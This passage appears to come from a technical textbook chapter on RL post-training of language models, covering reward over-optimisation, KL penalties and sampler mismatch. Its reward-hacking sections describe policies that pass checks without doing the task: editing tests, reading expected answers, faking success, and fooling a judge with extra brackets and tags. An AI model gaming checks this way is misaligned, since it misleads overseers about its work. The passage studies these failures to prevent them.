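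Wu and Choudhury's method for transferring preferences from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%. The method helped less when the new task was much harder. For a reward model trained on short arguments and applied to long essays, it raised the rank correlation with the correct scores from 0.508 to 0.556. A reward model trained on labelled essays reached 0.855. These experiments changed the language, style or length of the text rather than the policy, so they give only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

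### Training the policy and reward model together

A developer can also update the reward model throughout the run. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics, using a rule-based checker to produce the reward model's training data. In each step, the reward model scores 16 responses to a question, and GRPO updates the policy. The system then picks a response that the checker accepts and has a language model rewrite it to reach a wrong answer. If the checker rejects the rewrite, the system trains the reward model on the pair, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

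The checker, Math-Verify, suits this purpose because the responses it accepts are rarely wrong. In a test on 1,098 responses, 96% of those it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct ones. Rejecting many correct responses does little harm when the system needs only one correct response per question. The reward model can still give credit to correct responses that the checker rejects because of their format.

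The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The fixed and updated reward models started out identical.

| Reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Updated reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With the fixed reward model, both policies performed much worse at the end of training than at the start. At around step 120, the Qwen policy's training reward jumped to nearly 1 while its accuracy on MATH-500 fell, which suggests that it had learned to produce bad responses that the reward model scored highly. Updating the reward model prevented this, but barely changed the reward model's accuracy on a standard test, which was 89.4% before training and around 89.7% during the run. The test would therefore have been little help in predicting that training would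 fail with the fixed reward model and succeed with the updated one.

The improvement over the checker alone was only about half a point, which may not justify the extra memory and computation. The developer has to hold the reward model in memory as a network that is still being trained, which would raise GRPO's memory use from 140 GB to 238 GB in the earlier example with 7-billion-parameter models. The system also has to generate a false solution for each suitable question. It needs problems with known answers, so it doesn't work for tasks where a reward model is the only option.

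Updating two models at once can also make training unstable, because each has to learn while the other is changing. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, where they trained a reward model with two parts, one that writes grading criteria and a judge that applies them. They froze each part while training the other, starting with the judge. This is a way to make joint training more stable, but it doesn't keep the reward model up to date with the policy, which they trained only afterwards.

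### How a fixed check depends on the policy

A rule-based check isn't fitted to earlier responses, so it can't go out of date the way a reward model does. But it can become less useful as the policy improves.

Razin and colleagues' result about low variance applies to any reward, including a pass-or-fail check. If the policy passes with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. When the pass rate gets that high, the developer needs harder tasks. Training on tasks that have become too easy mostly wastes computing, while an outdated reward model can push the policy in the wrong direction.

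Gaps in a check can also matter more as the policy improves. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list, and none of the tests include repeated values. At first, 30% of the policy's programs are correct, 60% fail in obvious ways, and 10% work but delete repeated values. The tests accept both the correct programs and the ones that delete values. If training eliminates the obvious failures and the ratio between the other two kinds stays the same, 75% of programs will be correct and 25% will delete repeated values.

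The tests have not changed, but the share of wrong programs they accept has risen from one in seven to all of them. J, the difference in average reward between correct and incorrect responses, has fallen from 0.86 to 0, so the reward no longer favours correct programs. A checker's error rates therefore need to be measured again on the current policy's responses. In this case the fix is easy because one more test would catch the error, but someone has to notice that the test is missing.

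## How each kind of reward is exploited in long training

A reward measures only part of what a developer wants, and long training gives the policy millions of chances to find responses that score well without being good. A policy trained against a reward model usually over-optimises it, so that the score keeps rising after the quality of the responses has begun to fall. If the reward is based on a rule instead, the policy can learn to pass the check without doing the task.

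### A reward model in place of people

Studying over-optimisation requires measuring true quality throughout training, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model in place of human judges. They treated the scores of this "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, as the true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

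They did this both with PPO and with best-of-N sampling, where a larger N means stronger optimisation. In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. They plotted the gold score against

d = √KL(π ‖ π_init)

where π_init is the policy before optimisation. For best-of-N, a formula gives the divergence directly: log N − (N − 1)/N. Choosing from 16 responses gives a d of about 1.4, and choosing from 1,000 gives about 2.4. Two curves fitted the results well:

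- best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy. The constants α and β come from fitting each curve to the data, and they differ between the two methods. This β is not the KL coefficient, which Gao and colleagues set to 0 in nearly all their reinforcement learning runs.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

- best-of-N: α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β) and the gain is α²/(4β)
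- reinforcement learning: α − β log d − β = 0, so d = e^(α/β − 1) and the gain is β · e^(α/β − 1)

With best-of-N, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at a d of 2.5, where it has gained 1.25 standard deviations. Reaching that peak takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. The gain falls to zero at a d of 5, but reaching that distance would take about 200 billion responses per prompt. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the last one. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gold score under reinforcement learning peaks at a d of about 4.5 and returns to its starting level at about 12.2.

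Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be exactly right near the start, because its slope there would be infinite.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, while α in reinforcement learning hardly changed. Because β is in the exponent, a modest reduction moves the peak much further out. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.33 moves the peak from 4.5 to 7.6. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller policy and peaked at almost the same divergence.

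Random error alone would not make the gold score fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy score would be a gain in the gold score, which would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the distribution shift described in the previous section, which moves the policy toward responses where the proxy's errors are no longer random.

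### How the curves have held up

Training without a reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with quality judged by GPT-4. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

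Retraining the reward model reduces over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that covering a distance d in k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with a gold reward model. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the base policy each time was the most robust method, but it left less room for optimisation.

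The original study found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence limit of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

A developer with few comparisons should therefore stop at a small divergence, and the divergence they can allow grows only as the logarithm of the dataset's size. The proof models the rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution.

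To test the rule, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and log M explained 99.0%, too close to tell which is the better rule, but the square root fit the larger proxies better. A linear function of M explained only 57.1% for the smallest proxy. When the researchers added noise by changing about a third of the labels, the fit was slightly looser.

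If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. At the $4 per comparison assumed earlier, the cost would rise from $2,400 to $1.2 million. These experiments used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses, so the rule still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

All of this work uses a model as the ground truth, so it leaves out a second source of error, mistakes in human labels. People sometimes choose responses that only look right, and a proxy reward model that matched their labels perfectly would still reward those responses.

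### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The usual defence against over-optimisation is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference model on the assumption that a nearby policy can't do much harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this assumption can fail if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors.

They write the reward as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. For example, a probability of 1/t³ is heavy-tailed, while e^(−t) is light-tailed. Suppose a policy behaves like the reference model except that it raises the probability of an error above t to 10/t. This increases the average reward by about 10 or more. The table shows the KL divergence this requires.

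| Error threshold t | Share of responses above it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a light tail, the same gain in reward always takes a divergence of about 10, but with a heavy tail the policy can achieve it with almost no divergence by exploiting rarer and more extreme errors. Nearly all of the policy's responses are then only as good as the reference model's, so the average reward is huge but quality doesn't improve.

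The result holds only if the errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is not. The proof shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a penalty will more likely increase the reward and the divergence together. They see more danger when developers adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a fixed value, as Ziegler and colleagues did, because the policy can then gain reward by making rare exploits more extreme without increasing the divergence. Bounding the reward rules out the failure, but it can distort the objective where extreme outcomes matter. For instance, a bounded reward gives a stock-trading agent no reason to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a large one.

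Open reward models don't seem to meet the main condition. One 7-billion-parameter model's scores for 16,000 ordinary responses were roughly normally distributed. An automated search for sequences with extreme scores found none that a policy could usefully exploit. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out larger errors elsewhere.

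Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw quality fall, probably because the errors were not independent of quality. The responses that a proxy overrates most tend to be bad ones.

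Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, deliberately made the rewards heavy-tailed. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and raised the reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. This preserves every ranking but stretches the extremes. At the 8th power, a score of 3 becomes 256 times a score of 1.5 instead of twice as large.

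With a KL penalty, scores from a stronger reward model first rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference model. The scores were much steadier with a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on responses whose probability has risen greatly. The experiment supports the mechanism, but Zhang and colleagues note that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the result gives little evidence of how often the failure happens in practice.

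A small KL penalty does little to stop a model from exploiting a pass-or-fail check, even though the reward can't have a heavy tail because no response scores above 1. If an exploit has a probability of one in a million under the reference model, using it half the time requires a KL divergence of about 6.2. At a KL coefficient of 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the penalty is 0.006, compared with a possible reward gain of 0.5.

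### How DeepSeek limited its reward models

For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided all neural reward models, including those that score individual steps. Guo and colleagues explained that they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining the reward model would take more computing and complicate the training pipeline.

The *Cooper* experiment described earlier supports this choice under more controlled conditions. With the same mathematics problems and algorithm, training with a fixed reward model made the policy less accurate, while training with a rule-based checker made it more accurate.

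General requests have no such checker, so DeepSeek used reward models for them. The last stage of R1's training had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added general instructions and preference rewards only in the final 400. Guo and colleagues explain that more steps with the preference reward may lead to reward hacking.

Even this short exposure came with large gains on general requests. Over the whole stage, scores rose from 62.1% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6% to 92.3% on Arena-Hard, both of which are judged by a language model. AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. Part of the gain on general requests may reflect similar judging criteria in the reward model and the tests, because DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's prompt format to judge the response pairs that trained the helpfulness reward model.

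The limit of 400 steps is specific to this run. How far a policy moves in one step depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the penalty, so another developer might see over-optimisation much earlier or much later.

### Passing a check without doing the task

A check tests for something that normally follows from doing the task, such as a correct output, but a policy may learn to produce it without doing the task. The Fibonacci problem from the first section had tests for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A program that returns 0, 1 and 55 for those inputs and nothing for any other passes every test. An agent with access to files might also edit the tests, read the expected answers from disk or make the test program report success before running the tests.

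Unlike the accidental checker errors discussed earlier, these exploits are something the policy can repeat reliably, so training makes them more common. The problem is worse on hard tasks. Suppose 15 of 16 responses are genuine attempts that fail and one passes by an exploit. With GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, the exploit gets an advantage of +3.87, compared with +1 for a correct response on a task that half the responses pass. The update makes the exploit much more likely, and the group contains no correct solution to reinforce.

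Training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy produces it by chance, which is likely in a long run. If one response in 10,000 contained an exploit, a run of 5.3 million responses, the size of R1-Zero's, would include about 530 such responses even if training never made them more common.

A policy can also exploit a reward with several parts by collecting the easy parts and neglecting the hard one. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about small-scale RLVR, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When the reward rises and test results get worse, Verma recommends examining each part of the reward separately and auditing the model's behaviour. If the policy has hacked a combined reward, Verma recommends making the other parts depend on correctness.

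Learning to exploit tests may also affect a model's behaviour on other tasks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that models learn more than isolated tricks as they grow and optimisation becomes stronger. It connects this change with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to bad behaviour in unrelated ones. Establishing such a link requires testing the model on tasks unrelated to its training and comparing it with a model that had similar training but no exploit to learn. A high rate of test exploitation is not sufficient evidence by itself.

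### Three kinds of reward under the same test

In their 2026 work on gradient regularisation, Ackermann and colleagues compared reward models, rules and language-model judges using nearly the same training method. They expected exploits to sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change in the policy's weights can change the average reward a lot. For example, a response with excess brackets might fool a judge, while a slightly different response with the same meaning would not.

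The policy therefore maximises

average reward − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where ∇J is the gradient of the average reward with respect to the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. A large gradient means that the reward is changing steeply. The penalty steers training towards flatter regions but, unlike a KL penalty, doesn't tie the policy to its starting point. The method estimates the extra term by computing the gradient a second time at slightly shifted weights. In one mathematics experiment this lengthened the policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

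The table shows results for Qwen2.5 policies with 1.5 billion parameters. The first row gives the win rate against reference responses, as judged by GPT-4.1 nano. The other rows give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems.

| Source of reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
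| Rules | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The two GSM8K rows differ only in the source of the correctness reward, which makes the comparison unusually direct. Without a penalty, the policy trained with rules nearly doubled its accuracy, while the one trained with a judge lost almost all of its accuracy. The judge was a small Qwen model that was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Policies learned to get undeserved high scores by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. Even with the gradient penalty, the policy trained with the judge was less accurate than the one trained with rules and no penalty.

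The 1.5-billion-parameter GSM8K results come from single runs. The order was the same for a smaller policy trained three times in each condition. Without a penalty, it averaged 52.1% with rules and 20.7% with the judge. The gradient penalty raised these averages to 56.2% and 41.0%.

Ackermann and colleagues also looked for reward hacking under rule-based rewards. On GSM8K, the policy trained without a penalty concentrated on the formatting part of the reward at the expense of accuracy. On MATH, which is harder, they grouped the questions by how often the original model solved them. Without a penalty, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest group rose from 83.0% to 87.0% and then to 87.9%. With the gradient penalty, accuracy on the hardest group reached 16.2%.

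The researchers call this a form of hacking, but it is mild. The policy answered the easy questions correctly, so it did not exploit the checker on them. It learned unevenly, and the declines are small compared with the judge's collapse.

The size of the gradient may serve as a warning, since it grew when the policy began to exploit the judge. But a reward could also be wrong across broad, flat regions, where the penalty would not help and might encourage hacking. The experiments used only small models, and the theory assumes a continuous set of possible responses, but text is discrete.

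### How far verifiable rewards resist over-optimisation

Verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation when the check covers nearly everything the developer wants. The evidence is strongest for mathematics problems with a short final answer. The GSM8K and *Cooper* experiments each kept the task fixed and changed the reward, and R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose over a run of 10,400 steps, far longer than DeepSeek was willing to train with a preference reward. The same reasoning applies to formal proofs, provided the formal statement matches the intended problem.

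This evidence doesn't extend to every task that a program can score, and we can infer little about coding or agent tasks from accuracy on short mathematics problems. Three tests for a function leave most of its behaviour unchecked, so they resemble a reward model trained on too few comparisons. With software agents, there is also a risk that the policy can access the check itself. Where no program can tell whether an agent has finished its task, a language model has to decide, and the policy may learn to exploit the language model's mistakes, as the GSM8K policy did with brackets.

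When no program can check a response, it may help to turn preferences into explicit rules and have a language model grade the response against them. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, had DeepSeek-R1 explain human and AI preferences and extract rules from its reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then judged whether each response met each rule, and they added the share of rules met to an ordinary reward model's score. They report less reward hacking over two episodes of training than with the reward model alone. But the grader was not fully consistent, giving its more common answer about 83% of the time on average when it judged the same response 100 times.

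Even a reliable rule-based reward leaves out some of what people want. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, but this didn't affect its reward for a correct answer. For R1, Guo and colleagues added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

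## Measuring and limiting drift with the KL penalty

Adding a reward to counter each unwanted change, as DeepSeek did for mixed languages, works only for changes a developer has noticed. The KL penalty is more general because it penalizes any movement away from the reference model. It constrains training very differently when the reward is a learned score than when it is a pass-or-fail check, and many recent RLVR recipes leave it out.

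### Estimating the divergence from samples

Training systems estimate the KL divergence from responses the policy has just generated. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of the course that accompanies his textbook, shows how this works token by token. Both models process the response to find the probability they would have given each token, and the system adds up the differences in log probability:

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = Σ_t [log π(y_t|x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t)]

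Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is everything in the response before it. Suppose the policy gave the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and the reference model gave them 0.9, 0.25 and 0.4. The differences in log probability are 0, 0.69 and 0.69. They add up to 1.39 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, so the policy is four times as likely as the reference model to write this response.

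The estimate from a single sample can be negative, even though the true divergence can't. Researchers therefore also use two other estimators. With u = π_ref/π for the sampled text, the three are

- k1 = −log u
- k2 = ½(log u)²
- k3 = u − 1 − log u

The table compares them for a choice between two words.

| Next word | Policy | Reference model | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 50% | 25% | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
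| "thus" | 50% | 75% | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| Average | | | 0.144 | 0.161 | 0.144 |

The true divergence is 0.144, so k1 and k3 are right on average and k2 is slightly too high. k3 varies much less than k1 and is never negative. Guo and colleagues used k3 for DeepSeek-R1.

An estimator that gives the correct KL on average can still have the wrong gradient. If the training code treats k1 as a loss on the sampled text and differentiates it, the average gradient is zero, because raising the probability of some responses always lowers that of others. k1 therefore belongs in the reward, where the algorithm treats it like any other gain or loss. Differentiating k3 does pull the policy back toward the reference model, but its average gradient is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π_ref). The two gradients are nearly the same while the models are close together.

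The total divergence also depends on response length. Even 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over a 10,000-token response. Figures from two projects are comparable only if both projects measure divergence per token or both measure it per response.

Developers also watch the divergence to check that training is working. Lambert shows a training log for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained with a verifiable reward and no KL penalty. Over about a million responses, the reward climbed, while the divergence rose and then fluctuated. He considers this healthy, but a very large divergence usually means a bug or a broken model.

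### The ideal policy under the penalty

The standard objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

where the sums run over all possible responses. Because r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

The quantity π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) isn't a probability distribution, since it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives one:

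π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy being trained, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is π*, where the divergence is zero. Lambert calls π* the reward-tilted reference. It multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. A large β keeps these factors close to 1, and a small β makes them differ widely.

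DPO rearranges the same result to solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. The β log Z term cancels when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt.

### Pass-or-fail rewards and learned scores

Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, a correct answer earns 1 point and β is 0.5. The ideal policy multiplies the probability of every correct response by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, and leaves the wrong ones unchanged before renormalising. Its success rate is

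(0.2 × 7.39) / (0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8) ≈ 65%

The divergence from the reference model is

0.65 × log(0.65/0.2) + 0.35 × log(0.35/0.8) ≈ 0.47 nats

The objective for this policy is about 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.41. A policy that was always correct would have a divergence of at least log 5, about 1.61 nats, because its correct responses would have to become five times as likely on average. Its objective would be at most 1 − 0.5 × 1.61 = 0.195, slightly worse than the 0.2 without training. At this β, the penalty prevents the policy from reaching perfect accuracy.

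Lowering β removes the obstacle, but the ideal divergence still never exceeds 1.61 nats. The general limit is log(1/p), where p is the initial success rate. This limit is always finite, though it is larger for hard questions (about 3.9 nats when p is 2%).

A learned score has no such limit. If the scores of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the ideal policy raises the average score by 1/β and diverges from the reference model by 1/(2β²). The table compares the two cases.

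| β | Success rate, pass or fail | Divergence (nats) | Gain in learned score | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.47 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 97% | 1.45 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 1.61 | 10 | 50 |

Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 hardly changes anything with the pass-or-fail reward, but with the learned score it doubles the gain and quadruples the divergence. At a β of 0.1, half of the ideal policy's responses would have scores that the reference model reaches less than once in 10²³ attempts. Reward models are unreliable this far from their training data. Real scores don't follow a normal curve that far out, but lowering β still concentrates the policy on ever fewer responses.

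Real training can also drift further than the ideal policy, even with a pass-or-fail reward. The ideal policy keeps the relative probabilities of all the correct responses unchanged. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ways of writing the correct answer, each with a probability of 0.02% under the reference model. A policy that always uses the same one also earns the full reward, but its divergence is log 5,000, or about 8.5 nats, compared with 1.61 for the ideal policy. At a β of 0.001, the extra drift adds only 0.007 points to the penalty, so the penalty does little to prevent it. Updates for one question can also change the model's responses to unrelated questions, because all its responses depend on the same weights.

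### From a target divergence to no penalty

Ziegler and colleagues didn't fix β in their 2019 work with GPT-2. They chose a target divergence and adjusted β after each measurement:

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1e)

If the target is 10 nats and the measured divergence is 15, e is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the divergence stayed that high, β would double in 35 adjustments. Runs with different random seeds ended up at about the same divergence, which made them easier to compare. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" had tested a cruder version that doubled or halved β.

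According to Lambert, developers later went back to a small fixed β. The Allen Institute's training code, open-instruct, uses 0.05, the same value as one of the Tülu 3 models.

A fixed β can be hard to choose for a learned reward. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) trained models to combine N numbers into a target K, a task where either a program or a trained reward model can score the answers. With PPO and no penalty, performance improved steadily when the program gave the reward. With the reward model, it improved for 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level. A strong penalty held back learning, and a weak one didn't prevent the decline. The researchers instead restricted the policy to tokens that were fairly likely under the reference model.

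DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a penalty, but a very loose one, with a β of only 0.001 and a new reference model every 400 steps. Each replacement allows the policy to tilt again from wherever it has got to. If training reached the ideal policy in each of k periods, the result would be

π_ref(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β), renormalised

where π_ref is the original reference model. This is the same as using one reference model throughout and dividing β by k. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps contain 26 such periods.

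In the example with a normally distributed learned score and a β of 1, the score would rise by 1 point each period, at a divergence of 0.5 nats from the latest reference model. After 26 periods, the policy would be 338 nats from where it started, even though the penalized divergence would never exceed 0.5 nats, so the penalty doesn't limit total drift. R1-Zero was safer than this example because it was mainly rewarded for correct answers, which have the finite ideal described above.

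Other developers removed the KL penalty altogether. In *Q&A 3* of the same course, Lambert lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, Skywork OR-1 and Mistral AI's Magistral among the 2025 reasoning projects that used a β of zero. DAPO, an open reinforcement learning system from the same year, also dropped the penalty, as did the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 in 2026. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training without the penalty and notes that recent large open systems have converged on leaving it out.

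### The case for dropping the penalty

Developers give several reasons for removing the KL penalty. DAPO removed it because a model learning to reason at length has to explore text that the original model would rarely produce. *GLM-5* (2026) removed it from training on mathematics, science, code and tool use "to accelerate RL improvement". Removing the penalty also saves memory, because training no longer needs the reference model.

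Lambert broadly accepts the more basic argument that the KL penalty exists mainly to protect an imperfect reward model, and that a verifiable reward needs less protection. The Tülu 3 team also found that RLVR changed behaviour selectively, so a model could learn mathematics without getting worse at unrelated tasks.

The comparison by Ackermann and colleagues in the previous section supports this argument, at least for school-level arithmetic. The KL penalty made almost no difference to the policy trained with rules, but prevented the collapse of the one trained with a language-model judge.

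Long tasks with tools are a harder test. In *Tmax*, which Lambert co-wrote, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to carry out tasks in a command-line terminal, with automatic tests as the reward. Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but also lowered the reward, so they left it out of the final recipe (β = 0). Even without the penalty, the 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult terminal tasks, rose from 21% to 33%.

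The penalty made training somewhat more stable, which is evidence that it can be useful even when the reward is verifiable. It also lowered the reward, by an amount that may depend on β, but the paper gives no figures for different values of β.

*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) found no such benefit. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on arithmetic problems using responses from much older versions of the policy. A penalty with a β of 0.001 didn't prevent the collapse, and it lowered the best accuracy the model reached. They tried only one coefficient in this experiment, and a larger one might have acted differently. But the penalty measured distance from the original model, and the problem was the distance between the current policy and the older versions that had written the responses.

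### Drift from the policy that generated the data

Reinforcement learning assumes that the responses in a batch come from the policy it is updating. In practice they come from a copy, called the sampler and written μ. The policy and the sampler can differ in two ways, which *T1* (2026), another project on terminal agents, keeps separate in its notation.

One difference between the policy that generates responses and the policy being trained is that the first may have older weights. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the policy had been updated 15 times before it trained on the last batch. When generation and training run simultaneously, the weights used for generation are older still. T1 trains on responses from the previous version of the policy, and Ivison and colleagues allowed a lag of up to four steps.

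The other difference is the software. Large systems generate text with one program built for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute updates with a different one, such as Megatron. These programs round numbers differently and carry out some operations in a different order, so they give slightly different probabilities even with identical weights.

Training corrects for both differences by multiplying each token's update by the ratio π/μ. This works only approximately, because changing one token's probability also changes how often the policy reaches everything that follows. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit on the resulting error:

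error ≤ 2ξ · T(T − 1) · D²

T is the maximum length in tokens and ξ is the largest possible reward. D is the largest total variation between the two models at any token, where total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If ξ is 1 and D is 0.001, the error is at most 0.02 for 100 tokens. For 1,000 tokens the limit is about 2, which is more than the reward's whole range and so guarantees nothing. A second limit in the same paper grows more slowly with length, but it also weakens as differences accumulate over a response.

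Long tasks with tools make the mismatch worse in several ways:

- **Age.** A rollout can take more than an hour, during which the policy may receive many updates.
- **Accumulation.** *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a difference at one token changes the context of every later token. If the ratio were 1.001 at each of 10,000 tokens, the ratio for the whole response would be about 22,000.
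- **Tokenisation.** An agent's messages may pass through other software as text. Converting them back can split the same words into different tokens, so training would update tokens that the policy never chose. GLM-5's system avoids this by passing on the original tokens.
- **Unfamiliar contexts.** An engineering post from Microsoft (2026) reports that tool results often put the model in situations the reference model would consider unlikely. The instability that follows may not show up in the overall KL divergence.

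In their pilot experiments, Ivison and colleagues saw no instability with fewer than five turns per task, but instability increased after ten turns. They also found that the Qwen 3.5 models were more prone to numerical mismatch than the older Qwen 3. Computing the last layer at higher precision greatly reduced the largest mismatches.

Small numerical differences can have large effects when a model makes a discrete choice. GLM-5 attends only to the 2,048 earlier tokens that a small component ranks as most relevant. Some fast implementations of this selection could give different results for the same input, and with them performance dropped sharply after a few training steps. A slightly slower implementation that always gives the same result fixed the problem.

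### Masking the affected tokens

PPO and GRPO already limit how far an update can move each token's probability, but the limit applies to the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Qi and colleagues argue that this ratio is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. The table uses their example of one rare token and one common one to compare the usual 20% limit on the ratio with an alternative limit of 0.1 on the absolute change in probability.

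| Sampler's probability | Policy's probability | Ratio | 20% limit on the ratio | Absolute change | Limit of 0.1 on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | Blocks | 0.0099 | Allows |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | Allows | 0.19 | Blocks |

The ratio limit blocks a change that affects 1% of the model's choices but allows one that affects 19%. DeepSeek relaxed the limit in another way, by setting ε to 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage. This lets a token become 11 times as likely before the limit applies. Guo and colleagues explain that a low value removes the updates for many tokens, and a high value can make training unstable.

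Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), the method Qi and colleagues propose, uses the absolute change. It sets a token's update to zero if two conditions hold:

- |π(y_t) − μ(y_t)| is greater than a threshold δ
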